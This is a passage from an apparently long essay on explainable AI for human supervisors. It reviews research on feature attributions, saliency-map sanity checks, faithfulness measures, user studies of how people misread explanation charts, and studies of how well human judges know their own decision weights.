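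Even a model that closely imitates another may rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had a weight in that model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history without using race at all. Both are correlated with race in the data, so the weight on race in the linear model could reflect how COMPAS uses those two features.

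Rudin also objects that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not how it uses them. In one of her illustrations, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same. She adds that users of an opaque model struggle to combine its output with outside information. For example, COMPAS doesn't count the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. She also argues that complexity makes data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half the forms will contain an error.

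Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate than opaque ones, at least for tables of meaningful features, though accuracy is the usual defence of opaque models. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three if-then rules, using only age, sex and number of past offences, matched COMPAS's error rates. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretable models helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting them improved performance much more. She proposes a rule that nobody may deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would make organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

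Her claim that explanations must be wrong depends on her definition. An attribution isn't meant to replace the agent, so it can be true but incomplete. Jacovi and Goldberg object instead that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other, and that researchers had applied the label to attention weights before doubts arose about them. This objection has little force against a formula with three terms, but more against a large model that its makers call transparent because of its design.

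The evidence on whether interpretability reduces accuracy is mixed, and *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin. It also covers a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off. That study found that interpretable models weren't inherently easier to explain, which is a difficulty for Rudin's argument.

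Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared opaque models, an interpretable model, and a predictor built from SHAP scores alone on the same datasets. They scored each by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Four kinds of opaque model averaged 0.917, and the interpretable model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, got 0.900. The SHAP predictor, which averages the scores into one curve per feature and adds up the curves, got 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer think this is some evidence against Rudin, because a user can keep the more accurate model and still learn nearly everything the interpretable one would have shown. But they also attribute the opaque models' remaining advantage to interactions between features, which no sum of separate curves can convey. The supervisor therefore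 can't inspect the part that makes the opaque model better, and this seems closer to Rudin's position than they allow.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, take a stricter position than Rudin. They think a second model built to explain an opaque one is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They want experts to verify the system's outputs, and they would leave the study of its internal workings to people who can use the technical detail.

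### What one chart can't reveal

Suppose the rejected applicant asks the officer whether a higher income would help. The chart shows +3 for income, which suggests it would. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a wide class of agents and methods, the chart can't reliably answer this question.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom, which makes the scores add up to the gap from the baseline:

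Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline

A method is linear, in their sense, if it treats features separately whenever the agent does. When the output is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score must be what it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof that the two can't coexist, which is a mistake.)

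The officer's question concerns a small window around the applicant's value, say incomes within 2,000 of 46,000. The theorem also assumes, first, that the feature can vary continuously through this window and some way beyond it, and that the baseline includes some values just outside it. Second, it assumes that the class of possible agents includes agents that behave in any chosen way inside the window and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition.

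The argument then goes as follows.

1. Take an agent that adds up separate effects of its features. By linearity, the income score depends only on the curve relating income to points.
2. By completeness, that score is the height of the curve at the applicant's income minus its average height over the baseline.
3. The officer's question is about the curve inside the window. Bending the curve outside the window changes the baseline average without affecting the answer.
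4. For any behaviour inside the window, some agent therefore shows that behaviour and gives income any score one likes.

Two agents show the effect. Agent A is the first lender's formula. Agent B scores every feature except income in the same way. Its points for income rise by one per thousand up to 44,000, then fall by half a point for each thousand above that.

| Income (thousands) | Agent A, points relative to baseline | Agent B, points relative to baseline |
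|---|---|---|
| 40 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 44 | +2 | +4 |
| 46 (this applicant) | +3 | +3 |
| 48 | +4 | +2 |

Both agents produce the same chart for this applicant, with +3 for income, but more income would help the applicant under A and hurt under B. If the officer sees the chart and answers "it would help" with probability p, the officer is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B. These success rates add up to 1, as they would if the officer ignored the chart and flipped a coin. In the theorem, this is the bound specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, where each term is the officer's lowest success rate across agents of the relevant kind.

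The same construction shows that an officer can't tell from the scores whether the agent reacts to a feature at all, because a score of zero is compatible with any behaviour inside the window. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. The scores alone couldn't support that conclusion.

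Real training might rarely produce agents like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how the scores perform in less extreme cases. For a family of simple one-feature functions with a random coefficient, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether scores revealed which way to change a feature and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, though they concern small changes to one feature at a time, which is only one of the things a supervisor might want to know about.

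The theorem does not apply to several narrower questions. If the agent is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. If the change is tiny enough, the gradient gives the right answer whatever the baseline. Anyone who can run the agent can also try the change directly. The officer could enter the application again with an income of 47,000 and see what happens. Broader questions take more runs. To find out whether an agent reacts to a 5% change in any of ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the cases without false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the features do.

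A supervisor can also learn a good deal about an agent by looking at many charts together, even when a single chart can't answer a simple question about an applicant. The theorem covers only conclusions drawn from the scores for one case. Under agent B, applicants earning 44,000, 46,000 and 48,000 get income scores of +4, +3 and +2, so a plot of scores against income would show the decline. Selbæk and Hammer's predictor uses this kind of information. On 13 real datasets, the curves built from SHAP scores reproduced about 80% of the variation in the agents' outputs on new cases. LIME's curves reproduced 54%, mainly because LIME shrinks its scores, and rescaling them raised the figure to 76%.

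### Heatmaps that ignored the model

Doubts about faithfulness had started earlier, with heatmaps for image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that, at a minimum, a heatmap should change if the model does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its examples, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

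Plain gradients passed the test with random weights, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative ones along the way, failed because it produced nearly the same map for a network with random weights as for the trained one. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched. An edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, made pictures very similar to those from the methods that failed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified react to random weights.

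Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the images. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, even an untrained network's map may highlight the digit, which is also the right thing to highlight. They built tasks in which the right map differs from the one an untrained network would produce. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation correctly highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one.

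Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further faults in the test. First, random noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, randomizing the weights in the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, later layers can't recover that information, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the randomization. A very large change can therefore be a sign of a worse map.

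These critics undermine the verdict on particular methods, especially Guided Backpropagation, but none disputes that a method must depend on the model to explain it. The 2018 experiments still give supervisors a good reason not to judge a heatmap by its looks, because a neat outline around an object is not evidence that the agent used the object.

### Disagreement between methods and the dispute over attention

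In 2022, Krishna and colleagues raised another concern, which they called the disagreement problem. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means they rank the features in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.

The survey replies that asking which explanation is correct is usually the wrong question, since the methods measure different things. That is a fair defence of the methods, but it does little to help an officer who sees one chart and doesn't know that another method would have put a different feature first. It also goes too far, because one method can be better than another for a given purpose. Selbæk and Hammer compared SHAP with partial dependence curves, which show the agent's average output at each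 value of a feature. Partial dependence reproduced the agent's outputs slightly better on all five artificial datasets with independent features, as their theory predicted. SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features depend on each other.

The dispute over attention was about attention weights, which many language models compute to set how much each word contributes when they combine information from a text. Researchers displayed these weights as heatmaps because they are part of the computation and so seem to describe its steps. But a large weight on a word doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered, because the information stored at each word may already include information from neighbouring words by the time the model applies the weights.

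Jacovi and Goldberg recount that Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 against reading attention as an explanation, by looking for different attention maps that went with similar decisions on the same text. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised that approach the same year, arguing that a fair comparison needs whole models. They trained models that imitated the original model's decisions but gave different attention maps, which counts against attention as a unique account of the decision. They also found that some attention maps carry useful information about the model's behaviour.

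The two sides were partly testing different things. If faithfulness only requires a correct summary of inputs and outputs, two models with the same outputs should get the same explanation, and attention fails this test. If faithfulness requires describing the steps the model takes, two models can reach the same outputs by different steps, so different attention maps could both be right. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers should stop looking for single counterexamples, which they can always find, and measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

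### Measuring faithfulness

The most common measurement is deletion. The tester removes the features with the highest scores and checks whether the output changes a lot, or keeps only those features and checks whether it stays much the same. This tests a prediction that the chart seems to imply. But it assumes, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, that features contribute independently of each other. Deleting either document alone from the OR agent's input changes nothing, so a chart that gives both documents high scores would do badly on a deletion test. Deletion also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the agent may be reacting to the gap itself rather than to the loss of the feature. Binder and colleagues filled the gaps with blurred copies of the image to reduce this problem.

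Testing against planted ground truth avoids both difficulties. The tester builds a task in which only one part of the input can give the answer, trains a model on it, and checks whether the scores pick out that part. Yona and Greenfeld did this with paired photographs. However, the tester has to be sure the model learned the intended rule. Their classifier for paired photographs was right about 77% of the time, so it must sometimes have relied on something else. Success on a built task is also weak evidence that the scores would be faithful for an agent trained on loan records.

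The same method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Guided Backpropagation did badly when Binder and colleagues scrambled the model, but clearly beat plain gradients when they covered up parts of the image. Scrambling the model favours maps that change a lot, including noisy ones, while covering up parts of the image favours maps that find the regions the output depends on.

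Selbæk and Hammer tested the measures by deliberately damaging explanations. They added noise to the curves, or shuffled each curve so that, for instance, the effect of a high income was attached to a low one. A sound measure should rate the intact version as better, and random guessing would pick it half the time.

| Measure | What it rewards | Preferred intact version, all kinds of damage | Preferred intact version, shuffled curves |
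|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Scores that match the change in output when random groups of features go to their averages | 98% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding the outputs | Curves that reproduce the agent's outputs on new cases | 97% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | Scores that barely change when the input barely changes | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | Scores that match the change in output after small random nudges | 74% | 35% |
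| Sparseness | Scores concentrated on a few features | 35% | 29% |
| Complexity | Also concentration, with a different formula | 32% | 28% |

Sparseness and complexity usually gave the damaged explanation the better score, because noise tends to inflate a few scores and make the chart look more decisive. This matters for a supervisor because a chart with two or three long bars is easier to read and probably more convincing. Neither measure is meant to capture faithfulness, but benchmarks often report them next to measures that are. Max-sensitivity did well here, but a chart that never changed would get a perfect score on it. The test is also biased, as Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge, because damaging curves favors a measure built on curves.

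More recent work hasn't produced an agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that develops several faithfulness tests, reports that conclusions still vary by task and model and calls validation an open problem. A lender who describes a chart as faithful should therefore name the test, the agent and the kind of change tested. Whether more faithful scores would help the people who read them is a separate question. An agent's owner can also make its scores look harmless while barely changing its outputs, so a supervisor can't rely on a reassuring chart if the owner had a reason to mislead.

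## Understanding the display and predicting the model from it

Even a perfectly faithful chart helps only if the supervisor can read it. This premise is easier to test than faithfulness, because researchers can give people an explanation and check what they are able to do with it. For a loan officer, four abilities matter:

- Predicting the output. If the next applicant earns 50,000, has missed two payments and has spent six years at the same address, an officer who understands the first lender's agent can work out that it will give 65 points and a pass.
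- Stating the rule, for example that each missed payment costs five points.
- Saying what would change the output. The rejected applicant was eight points short, so an extra 16,000 of income or two fewer missed payments would have been enough.
- Recognising what the display leaves out. The chart has no information about whether missed payments make people more likely to default, or about how often the agent is right.

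An officer can have some of these abilities without the others. Most experiments test prediction, using a task called forward simulation. People study some of the agent's outputs together with explanations, then predict its outputs on new inputs. This ability matters because anyone who judges the agent as a whole needs some idea of what it will do in future cases, and people who can't predict its outputs in simple new cases probably don't have one. A supervisor doesn't need the predictions themselves, since the actual output is usually visible.

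The test needs careful design because an explanation can reveal the answer. An officer who knows that the average applicant gets 68 points can add up the attributions on the rejected applicant's chart, get −21, and work out a score of 47 without knowing anything about how the agent works.

### Predictions from accurate and inaccurate heatmaps

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more faithful explanations give people a better understanding. They showed line graphs to 200 people with university degrees and asked whether an AI system would assign each graph to class A or class B. Each line wandered randomly over 200 time points, and the researchers had added a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B) somewhere along it. The random movement produced bumps of similar size, so participants couldn't tell by eye which one determined the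 class. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that did, but the position of that stretch didn't indicate whether the answer was A or B. Participants had to discover for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered.

Each participant made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. One group saw correctly placed heatmaps. For the other three groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmaps sideways, so that 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area overlapped the stretch that mattered. The rest covered a neighbouring part of the line that was irrelevant to the class.

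| Overlap with the right stretch | Mean accuracy (guessing gives .50) | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | 2 of 48 |

The averages combine people who worked out the task with people who didn't. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test graphs right, while many of the others stayed close to guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15. Less accurate heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who could predict the AI well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

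Most participants who saw correct heatmaps still couldn't state the rule. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, only 14 of the 51 mentioned peaks or valleys. Twelve of those 14 also predicted well, but so did nine people who described a wrong pattern and two who reported none. Some of them may have known more than they could put into words, since an abstract shape on an unlabelled graph is hard to describe. Being able to state the rule still matters for supervision, because officers who can't say what the agent relies on can't compare it with what they think it should rely on. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, for example by saying that the AI looked at the hot areas, and didn't mention the line underneath.

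Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, where accuracy was close to chance, 40% and 37% still agreed. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately. A supervisor's confusion would therefore be a poor warning that a chart is misleading.

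### Is there a threshold?

Baer and colleagues interpret their results as showing a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which hardly anyone can learn to predict the AI from the heatmaps and making them less accurate has little further effect. They detected no loss of prediction accuracy between 70% and 55%, and could rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more.

However, accuracy with 70% correct heatmaps was already close to chance, so it could hardly fall further. The estimated losses from 100% to 85% (6.6 points) and from 85% to 70% (8.1 points) were similar, so a steady decline that stops at chance would fit the averages about as well as a threshold. It is also unclear whether an 85% correct heatmap is good enough, because its effect relative to a 100% correct one could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues call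 this comparison inconclusive.

Participants with misplaced heatmaps failed to learn the rule from 20 examples. During practice, only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose clearly above chance, which it did by the seventh graph. Someone who already knew the rule would have had a much easier task, and could probably have made some use of even the 55% heatmaps, which covered just over half of the peak or valley. A supervisor told in advance what an agent looks for might therefore cope better with imperfect heatmaps, but this experiment didn't test that.

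The bigger limitation is that the study used no real AI. Baer and colleagues fixed every class when they created the graph, so the simulated classifier was never wrong and followed a single simple rule. A correct heatmap was therefore right about both the classifier and the task. Supervisors most need an explanation when those two differ, for example when an agent relies on a spurious cue and a faithful chart shows that cue. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the two separately in a future study.

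Simulation let the researchers set the accuracy of the heatmaps exactly, but it makes their percentages hard to apply elsewhere. They measured accuracy as overlap with a known region, so a lender whose explanations get 85% on another measure, such as a deletion score, can't look up the result in the table. Every group also saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a bad one is worse than none. And the graphs were deliberately meaningless to the participants, whereas a loan officer already has ideas about income and missed payments, which could make up for a poor chart or make it more misleading.

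### Earlier tests with trained models

Hase and Bansal (2020) had already run forward-simulation tests with real models, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They tried LIME and four other kinds of explanation on text and tabular data, and measured how much each one improved people's predictions. They kept the explained cases separate from the test cases so that the explanations couldn't give away the answers. LIME helped people predict the output of a model for tabular data. The only other method with clear evidence of a benefit compares each case with a typical example. It helped people predict how the output would change if the input changed. Participants' ratings of an explanation didn't show how much it would help them.

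Colin and colleagues (2022) ran similar tests with heatmaps on images and found that the benefit varied widely across tasks. According to Baer and colleagues' summary of that study, there was no clear link between how well the heatmaps scored on standard measures of faithfulness and how well people predicted the model. On some datasets, people did worse with the methods that scored better. But the methods' maps also differed in appearance and complexity, so the study couldn't separate the effect of faithfulness from that of appearance. Baer and colleagues avoided that problem by changing only the position of the highlighted area.

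The three studies used different tasks, so they can't be compared directly, but LIME's success with tabular data suggests that influence scores are most likely to help with tables. The features in a table already have names, so a reader only has to learn how much each one counts and in which direction. With a heatmap, the viewer still has to work out what the model has found in the highlighted area, and many of Baer's participants got stuck at that step.

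### Feeling that one understands

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) used a display much closer to the loan officer's. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of default. The AI used seven features and was a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Cells were red where a feature raised the estimate above the average of 32% and blue where it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger SHAP values. Participants could hover over a cell to see the number, load other requests, and enter made-up applicants to see what the AI would predict.

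Chromik and colleagues tested whether people would fall for the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overrate how well one understands a complicated thing until one has to explain it. Participants rated their own understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 meant being able to name the features, 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and 7 meant knowing the effect of each value and how the features interact. Forty people took part with a moderator present, and another 107 took part alone online.

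| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the coloured table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The colours made the online participants feel that they understood more. In six of the eight test questions, participants placed an applicant in one of five ranges of risk, and in the other two they chose which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. On average, participants with a moderator answered 2.85 questions correctly and those online answered 2.66, where guessing would give 1.86. Once the online participants had seen their results, though, they rated their understanding lower than they had before they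 saw any explanation.

Participants did better than chance, so they had learned something about the AI. It isn't clear how much they learned from the colours, because everyone saw them before taking the test. It is unsurprising that ratings fell after a bad result, and the same might happen after any hard test. The timing is more worrying, because online participants stayed about as confident while they explained the AI and answered questions about it, and lost that confidence only when they saw how many answers they had got wrong. A loan officer's predictions of what the AI will do aren't normally marked, so the officer may never discover how many are wrong.

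The moderated group's ratings fell earlier, when participants had to write an explanation. They had also spent longer with the table, an average of 9.8 minutes compared with 3.8. Asking supervisors to explain the agent in their own words may therefore expose gaps in their understanding, but probably only if they make a serious effort.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, which gave some idea of where they went wrong. They tended to generalize from a few striking cases. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, without noticing that gender also affected the predictions. Some assumed that a feature must always push in the same direction, so that two dependants would have a larger effect than none, and called the AI illogical when this didn't hold. An officer who makes this mistaken assumption about models could reject a sound agent, even with a correct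 chart and sensible views about lending.

### Reading what the display leaves out

Missing information is harder to notice than wrong information. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They read explanations of models that predicted disease risk from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. All the models were simple and transparent, so any misunderstanding came from the reader rather than from an unfaithful explanation.

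Xuan and colleagues compared four types of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how one person's prediction would change as two of the features varied
- a sentence naming changes that would have given the person a low-risk result
- the model itself, as a formula or a decision tree

For each type, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation confirmed or contradicted one statement and gave no information about the other. For example, one statement about the bar chart was that glucose was the most important factor, which the bars showed. The other was that raising someone's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the bars showed the size of each feature's influence but not its direction.

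Participants were much better at judging statements about information the display gave than about information it left out. For given information, they judged 85% of the statements correctly with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the sentence and 50% with the model itself. For absent information, the sentence had the best result, 39%, which is not much better than the 33% expected from picking among three answers at random. The other types did significantly worse than the sentence. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average.

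People who did well on questions about the information shown were no better at recognizing what was missing. With the bar chart, those who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also more misleading. The bar chart and the map fit this pattern, since participants found them the easiest and often drew conclusions they didn't support. But each of the four types was tested with only one statement about missing information, and some statements may have been harder than others, so the ranking of the types is less certain than the general finding.

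People may also have got the statement about BMI wrong because of what they already believed. Most people have heard that a high BMI is bad for health, so participants could have assumed the direction of the effect and taken the chart to confirm it. This would be a particular problem for a supervisor, who is supposed to use the chart to check such beliefs. An officer who sees a long bar for income on a chart without signs may assume that the agent rewards a high income and feel reassured that it works as they expected, even though the chart doesn't show the direction of the effect.

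Three other misreadings are especially relevant to influence scores:

- Reading a score as causal, as if −15 for missed payments showed that paying on time from now on would make this applicant more likely to repay.
- Reading a score for one case as a global fact. The address cost the rejected applicant nine points and income added only three, but an applicant with an average time at the address and an income of 80,000 would get nothing for the address and 20 points for income.
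- Reading a missing score as no effect. Chromik and colleagues left a cell uncoloured if its feature moved the prediction by less than one percentage point. A plain cell could therefore hide a small effect, and several of them together could hide a larger one.

Chromik and colleagues saw participants make the global mistake when building rules from single cases. Neither they nor Xuan and colleagues tested how often people make the causal mistake or take a missing score to mean no effect. One of Xuan's bar charts included features with zero importance, but the decision tree it described never used them, so "no effect" was the right conclusion. Someone who learned from that chart to read zero as "no effect" would misread a Shapley chart in which a feature got zero merely because it matched the baseline.

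Xuan and colleagues doubt that a list of warnings beside the chart would be enough to prevent misreadings, since any explanation leaves out far more than a list could cover, and people may not know how to apply the warnings. They propose showing together explanations that each provide information the others leave out. For example, people who saw only the map tended to assume that its two features were the most important ones, and a bar chart beside it would correct them. This seems sensible, but they didn't test it, and a second display could cause misreadings of its own.

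### Choosing features that people understand

A reader may also fail to understand a chart because its features are obscure. An officer can't judge a score of −9 for "character" without knowing what the lender means by character and how it measures it. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for finding such features before anyone builds a model. People rate how far they agree with eight statements about a numerical feature, or nine about a categorical one. Rossberg and colleagues tested the statements on 1,440 participants, who each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring.

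The answers formed two groups. One covers whether people know what the feature represents and can interpret its values, such as telling whether a value is high or low. The other covers how the feature relates to the outcome, including whether it is important and whether the model should use it. All the answers are people's own opinions of how well they understand. Given the results from Baer's and Chromik's participants, it would be unwise to treat those opinions as proof of understanding.

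*Improving Explanations* tested the idea on two public datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one for predicting smoking from medical measurements. Its method takes the ten features that are most useful for prediction and keeps the five that people find most understandable. The resulting models were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than models that used the five most useful features, and one was slightly more accurate. In ratings by 54 people, hearing in the left ear scored worst of the medical features despite its familiar name, probably because people didn't recognise the scale on which the dataset records it.

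The way software stores a feature can also make explanations harder to understand. Many programs split a category such as contract type into several yes-or-no features, so the explanations listed a customer's contract as not month-to-month and not one-year, instead of as two-year.

In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) later tested the resulting explanations on people. In the medical data, the method replaced a liver enzyme and a measure of kidney function with age and weight. Accuracy hardly changed on either dataset. Limiting the model to five features reduced accuracy much more, at least on the medical data, where a model with all 24 features reached about 83% and both five-feature models reached about 75%. A lender who shortens a model to make its charts readable should therefore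 check how dropping features affects accuracy, as well as deciding which ones to keep.

When 59 participants rated the explanations one at a time, using more understandable features made no significant difference to the ratings. Another 60 participants saw two explanations of the same prediction side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the version with the more understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the phone company data and 200 of 300 for the medical data. Direct comparison is a more sensitive test, so the improvement may be real but small. Rossberg and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether participants understood the model better or only felt that they did.

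The questionnaire also mixes understanding with approval. A focus group participant in the 2025 study suggested asking whether a feature might introduce bias, as a postcode could in mortgage decisions. Rossberg and colleagues decided that this was unrelated to understanding, yet their final questionnaire includes the statement that it is fair for the feature to influence the outcome. An officer who knows what a postcode is but objects to its use would give it a low score. A lender who selects features by their total score will therefore tend to drop the ones that people object to. That may well be good, since the model stops using them. But finding nothing strange on the chart is then weaker evidence that the model is reliable, because the lender has already removed the features most likely to look strange.

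## The supervisor's own weights and how well people know them

An officer who can read the chart still needs something to compare it with. An officer who says "the address hardly matters" is claiming to give it a weight close to zero, but may not judge applicants that way. Psychologists have tested claims like this since the 1960s by comparing the weights people report with the weights their decisions imply.

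### Recovering weights from judgements

Suppose the officer rates 100 applications for creditworthiness. A regression then finds the weights on income, missed payments and years at the address that best reproduce the ratings. Afterwards the officer divides 100 points among the three features according to how much each one mattered. The results might look like this:

| Feature | Points the officer reports | Share implied by the ratings |
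|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 45 | 80 |
| Income | 35 | 15 |
| Years at address | 20 | 5 |

This officer ranks the features in the right order, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.87. But the officer reports more than twice as much weight on income as the ratings show. Most studies of self-knowledge report correlations, which largely miss this kind of flattening. When supervising an agent that weighs the features exactly as the officer does, this officer could conclude that the agent neglects income.

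The implied weights also depend on how researchers calculate them. A raw weight is the kind used in the loan formulas. A standardised weight also accounts for how much the feature varies across the cases, so that researchers can compare income with missed payments. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) estimated the weights of 14 people from three sets of cases with different correlations between the features. The raw weights didn't change significantly from set to set, but the standardised ones did, so a standardised weight depends partly on which cases the person judged.

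Like LIME with an agent, the regression only imitates the officer from outside, and it may not follow the steps the officer took.

### Evidence that people misreport their weights

In a 1971 review of the early experiments, Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people overestimate the importance of minor features and underestimate that of a few major ones. Harries (1995) reports this conclusion in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a thesis on British family doctors. In a 1970 experiment, 98% of participants said they had used all four available features, but only 26% had.

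Cook and Stewart (1975) tried seven ways of asking people for their weights, including dividing up 100 points, comparing features in pairs and estimating how many judgements each feature had influenced. Faculty members and graduate students judged applications for financial aid with three features and applications to graduate school with seven. For financial aid, the reported weights explained 72–76% of the variation in people's judgements, and the regression explained 79–83%. For graduate school, the figures were 49–58% and 67–76%. The way of asking made little difference. The gap was wider with seven features, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

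A regression has an advantage in this comparison because it is fitted to the judgements it has to explain. But Harries cites several studies in which it also did better on new cases.

The family doctors decided whether to prescribe certain drugs to hypothetical patients. On average, only four of the twelve or thirteen facts available about a patient influenced a doctor's decisions, and the doctors overrated the influence of several others. In a second task, they chose which facts to reveal before deciding. The weights they had reported matched how often they revealed each fact more closely than how much it influenced their decisions. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), a journal article on this research, suggests that doctors know how much they attend to each fact rather than how much it influences them. A loan officer who always checks income might likewise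 believe that income counts for a lot, even if it rarely changes the decision.

A mismatch doesn't prove that people lack self-knowledge, however. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argued that tests of awareness must ask about the information people really used and be sensitive enough to detect what they know. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, pointed out that self-insight studies measure both the weights behind a person's decisions and the weights in the person's description, and that either measurement can fail. An officer who rejects everyone with more than three missed payments has a clear rule, but neither a division of 100 points nor a weighted sum can express it. Harries concluded that linear modelling couldn't explain the doctors' poor self-knowledge, but it may explain some of the older results.

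### Picking out one's own weights from a set of charts

Reilly and Doherty challenged the pessimistic view by testing whether people could recognise their own weights as well as report them. Students judged job offers in a 1989 study and potential room-mates in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). According to Harries's account, the correlation between reported and implied weights was as low as 0.20 in the earlier study. But the students picked out their own weights from among those of other participants far more often than chance.

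People may find it easier to recognise their weights than to state them, just as multiple-choice questions are easier than open ones. Stating a weight means turning a vague sense of importance into a number, whereas people may be able to recognise their own chart by remembering just one unusual preference, such as a strong dislike of untidy room-mates.

Harries repeated the test with 32 of the doctors, about ten months after most of them had made their decisions. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of weights and had three guesses at which one was their own, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

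| Decision | Found the weights implied by their decisions | Found the weights they had reported |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol-lowering drugs | 17 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Drugs to prevent migraine | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Hormone replacement therapy | 1 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

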